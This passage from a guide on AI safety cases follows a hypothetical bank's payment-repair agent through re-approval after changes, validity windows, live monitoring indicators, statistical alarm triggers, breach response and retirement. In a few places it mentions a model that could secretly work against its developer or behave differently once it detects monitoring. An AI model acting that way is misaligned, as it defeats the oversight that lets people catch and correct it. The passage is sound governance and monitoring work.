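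How much a director needs to know depends on the claim. A director who doesn't understand language models can still check that the pilot can't release more than £25,000 in a day, by watching the payment system refuse a payment that would exceed the cap. But the claim of 1 error in 10,000 depends on whether the test cases were independent and whether staff would have noticed mistakes, and most directors will have to rely on an assessor for both. The hypothetical board can accept that because the cap holds even if the assessor is wrong.

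Some agents have no such cap. If an agent advised customers on their pensions, each bad answer could cost someone thousands of pounds, and the mistakes might not surface for years. The board would depend almost entirely on the experts' evidence, and here the objection is right. Training and a technically qualified director would help. Until the directors can follow the argument, or have their own adviser who can, they should keep the agent at T2 with a qualified person checking every recommendation.

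## Keep the case valid after approval

The invented bank's board approved a pilot for one model version, one set of permissions and a full team of repair clerks. Suppose the payment-repair agent passes the pilot and the wider rollout, and now releases 10,000 payments a month on its own. Its safety case can go out of date because somebody changes the agent, for example by connecting it to a new tool. It can also go out of date without any change by the bank, if the supplier alters the model, a new kind of fraud spreads, or three of the clerks who are meant to take over find other jobs.

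*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses DeepMind's argument that its model could not secretly work against the company. It recommends that a safety case list the events that force a reassessment and the conditions under which the case no longer holds.

### Changes that end an approval

Hsu and colleagues attach an "invalidation list" to each agent's claim and sort changes into those that void the claim, those that need part of the tests repeated, and those that have no effect. For the invented agent, the list might look like this:

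| Change | Approval | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | All four test stages |
| New tool or login permission | Void | Hazard analysis, attempts to break the limits, and the pilot |
| New type of customer, such as charities | Void for those customers | Replay and shadow running on their payments |
| Weaker control, such as a higher hourly cap | Void | Every test that relied on the old control |
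| New owner | Void until the new owner signs | No tests, but the new owner reads the case and questions the testers |
| New screen for the people who approve larger payments | Stands, with clerks repairing those payments meanwhile | The planted-error test |
| Payment-system upgrade that keeps the same limits | Stands, with releases paused meanwhile | Attempts to break each limit |
| Lower payment limit | Stands | Nothing |

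The first five rows broadly follow Hsu and colleagues, who treat where to draw the line between full and partial retesting as an open research question. The other rows are therefore the bank's own judgement.

A new model version voids the approval only when it replaces the old one. If the supplier still offers the old version, it can stay in use while the new one goes through shadow running. A new owner also affects the approval, even though the agent behaves the same, because the approval depends on a named person who understands the case and will act on it.

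When the bank retests only part of a system after each update, small declines can add up across versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", which includes showing no significant decline from the previous version. The bank should also compare each version with the one its board approved, to catch any cumulative decline.

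### Validity windows

A validity window is the period for which the bank may rely on a safety claim, and any material change ends it early. Hsu and colleagues use one month in both of their worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts. British oil platforms can go up to five years between thorough reviews, but they change much more slowly than AI agents.

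The invented bank can't repeat a three-month shadow run every month, so its monthly renewal could be a short check. The owner would confirm that nothing on the invalidation list has happened, that the measurements are in range and that the reserve staff are still available. The bank would review the full case once a year.

Hsu and colleagues also suggest that a claim should lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it. This is safer, because forgetting to renew a claim reduces the agent's autonomy rather than extending it. But if the agent switched off while its owner was on holiday, held payments would pile up. Instead, the payment system could warn the owner a week before the claim lapses, then require a clerk's approval for every release.

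### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to live measurements, so a bad reading casts doubt on a particular claim before the next review. The idea predates today's AI agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes self-reconfiguring software for an underwater vehicle. The designers leave part of the safety argument blank, and the running software fills it in with evidence for each new configuration.

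In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed something similar for the most advanced AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes their system, which links claims to live measurements and partly automates revising the argument when a measurement changes. They demonstrated it on a template for cyber-attack risks.

The measurements are usually called "safety performance indicators", a term from UL 4600, the automated-vehicle standard. An indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and a reading beyond the threshold means the linked claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), who include engineers from the Volkswagen group, point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. They therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators.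 If a customer reports a wrong payment and none of the bank's early-warning indicators had changed, those indicators need work too.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, address how far confidence should move. They split an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, starting from *r* successes and *s* failures:

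belief = r/(r + s + 2)
disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In one example, a component that spots traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty.

Simple counting reacts too slowly to new errors once the record is long. After 30,000 clean payments, the invented bank's belief that its agent gets a payment right would be 0.99993. If the agent then made three errors in one day of 476 payments, about 63 times the permitted rate, that belief would fall only to 0.99984. Herd and colleagues propose a rule that raises confidence gradually while readings stay within the threshold and cuts it immediately when they fall outside it.

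That suits a safety claim, but the bank would have to choose the threshold carefully. It has accepted about one wrong release a month, so a penalty for every error would count against an agent that was performing as the board approved. Herd and colleagues have also demonstrated their method only in a driving simulation.

Other pieces exist, but nobody seems to have combined them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how people validate agents, finds that most monitoring papers offer local safeguards and not a full chain from requirements to live evidence to documents an auditor can use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that live data can overwhelm the people who maintain a case, and that rewriting an argument automatically is complex. Some claims also can't be measured live, such as the claim that the bank has found all the hazards that matter.

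For one agent, the bank can get most of the benefit from a table that lists each claim, its measurement, its threshold and the person who acts on it.

### What to monitor

UL 4600 separates lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading ones, which give warning. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives the reason, which is that no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before correcting a car it suspects is unsafe. The invented bank could use one lagging measure and four leading ones:

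| Measure | What starts a review |
|---|---|
| Wrong releases found later | Four or more in a month |
| Attempts that the payment system blocked | Twice the usual weekly number, or any attempt to release a payment that screening has stopped |
| Share of payments the agent leaves for a person | A weekly figure outside 4% to 6%, if 5% was normal in shadow running |
| Time to stop in an unannounced drill | More than 15 minutes |
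| Approval behaviour | Approvers miss three of the month's ten planted errors, or the typical approval time halves |

If an agent suddenly starts trying to pay new accounts, either it has changed or somebody is trying to fool it, even if a limit blocks the payments. Staff may be tempted to ignore blocked attempts because they show that the limit worked.

The third measure is useful because there is plenty of data for it. At a rate of 5%, the agent refers about 119 of the 2,381 smaller payments each week to a person, and random variation would usually keep the number between 98 and 140. If the rate rose to 7%, or about 167 payments, the bank would notice within a week. A fall matters as much, because the agent may be guessing instead of asking for help.

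The agent shouldn't produce these figures itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent, because an agent that keeps information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when the firm approved it. If the hypothetical agent kept notes on past repairs, the bank would also need backups of those notes, so that it could restore an earlier version if a thief planted false information.

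### What NIST found hard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts agreed on the need to monitor AI after launch, but that there are few trusted standards for doing it. The paper draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 by NIST, the American standards agency, and attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

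Several of the difficulties would affect the invented bank. Correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to establish or never arrive. Firms struggle to set a baseline and decide how far from it is too far. Logs sit in different systems, suppliers release new versions quickly, and human reviewers can't keep pace as use grows. A model may also behave differently if it detects monitoring. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to improve it. One said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody found an anomaly.

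Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published work but didn't measure how often each problem occurs. For payments, the most important problem is probably that correct answers arrive late, and the bank can work out how much this weakens the monthly trigger.

### A trigger of four wrong releases

At the accepted rate of 1 in 10,000, the bank should expect one wrong release a month. If errors are unrelated, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ errors, the chance of four or more is:

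1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

For λ = 1 this is about 2%, and for λ = 5 it is about 73%. A review that starts at four errors would therefore be a false alarm in one month in 50, and would catch a fivefold worsening in the first month nearly three times out of four. Other triggers strike a different balance:

| Errors that start a review | False alarm at the accepted rate | Catches a doubling | Catches a fivefold worsening |
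|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |

None of these triggers quickly catches a doubling in the rate of wrong releases. With a trigger of four, the bank would take seven months on average to detect it, and by then the agent would probably have used up its limit of 12 wrong releases for the year. Related errors would cause more false alarms, but the bank should look at clusters anyway.

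An alarm doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. If the agent becomes five times worse in one month out of 50 and otherwise runs exactly at the limit, only about 44% of alarms would be genuine. Reviewers must be free to conclude that they found no fault, and should record how thoroughly they looked.

### When errors come to light late

These figures assume the bank knows about every wrong payment by the end of the month in which it was made. Suppose it finds half of them that month and the rest the next, when landlords ask for their rent. After a fivefold worsening, it would know of an average of 2.5 errors in the first month, and the chance of an alarm would fall from 73% to 24%. In the second month, late reports from the first bring the average back to five. The chance of no alarm after two months is 20%, compared with 7% if the bank had found every error at once.

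The delay is acceptable here because a fivefold rise in the error rate would cause about four extra wrong payments a month, or £3,200. The trigger would be almost useless for an agent whose errors take years to surface, such as one that advises on pensions.

Errors that nobody ever finds are a bigger problem for monitoring. If half are never found, the chance of catching a fivefold worsening stays at 24% every month. Lowering the trigger to three errors raises that chance to 46%. False alarms still occur in only 1.4% of months, because the bank also finds only half of the errors that occur at the accepted rate. To choose the trigger, the bank has to know what share of errors it finds, so it must keep planting known errors after launch. It should also record the date each wrong payment was made and update the counts for earlier months as late reports arrive.

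### After a breach

The bank reviews the agent after four wrong releases in a month, but that doesn't breach its criteria. A 13th wrong release within a year does breach them, and so does a never event or a serious fault that runs for more than 15 minutes or costs more than £25,000. An agent whose underlying rate is exactly at the limit would reach a 13th wrong release by chance in about 42% of years, compared with about 1% for an agent with half that rate. The bank therefore needs an agent whose rate is well below the limit.

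The response has five steps, and the bank should write them down before launch:

1. **Reduce authority.** The payment system makes a clerk approve every release. Five clerks can check all of the day's 476 smaller payments if each takes about four minutes, so customers need not wait.
2. **Stop.** After a never event or a serious fault, or if nobody knows which payments are affected, staff withdraw the agent's logins.
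3. **Report.** The owner tells the Chief Risk Officer and the board, and the bank repays customers without waiting for an explanation. The legal deadlines for reporting incidents run separately.
4. **Repair.** Staff find the cause and the claim in the safety case that turned out to be false, and record why nobody had doubted it. The repair is itself a change, so they check it against the invalidation list.
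5. **Reapprove.** The body that first approved the agent decides whether it may resume, starting with a capped pilot.

Software can take the first two steps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a monitor that checks every event in the agent's log and can pause the agent, undo an action or call in a person. The invented bank can't rely on undoing a payment, so its monitor should pause the agent first. A person who doesn't run the agent should always have to approve restoring its authority.

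### Revising the criteria

After two false alarms, the head of payment operations may propose raising the trigger from four to five. That would cut the chance of catching a fivefold worsening from 73% to 56%. The proposal should include both percentages, and whoever approved the old trigger should decide.

The definition of an error can drift while the limit stays the same. If the team starts to class a payment to a customer's old landlord as the customer's mistake, the error rate falls although the agent is no better. Goodhart's law applies here because the managers who classify the errors may also have to meet the limit. Someone outside the team should classify the errors, and the bank should recount past errors whenever a definition changes.

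The bank can review its criteria on a fixed date each year, which makes it harder to time a change to excuse a bad result. A looser limit should apply only to payments made after the change, so that past breaches still count as breaches, but a tighter one can take effect immediately. If the agent has made only three errors in a year, the bank should consider lowering the limit of 12, because the agent could otherwise make four times as many errors without breaching it.

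### Retiring the agent

A firm may retire an agent because the supplier withdraws the model, nobody will take over as owner, or retesting costs more than the agent saves. Little published guidance covers this stage. Hsu and colleagues list rollback and deprecation (formally phasing out a component) among the controls for platforms that host agents, but do not describe the steps.

The invented bank should first decide who will repair the payments, and train them while the agent is still running. It should then withdraw both logins, have someone check that they no longer work, and remove the agent's connection to the payment system. It should do the same for any old version kept just in case. The function that ruined Knight Capital had been unused for nine years but was still on a server.

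Some wrong payments will be discovered only after the bank has retired the agent. The bank should keep the logs, the model's version record and the safety case for as long as customers can complain, which in the UK can be six years or more. It should also name someone to answer those complaints. If the supplier holds any of the logs, the bank needs to copy them before the contract ends.
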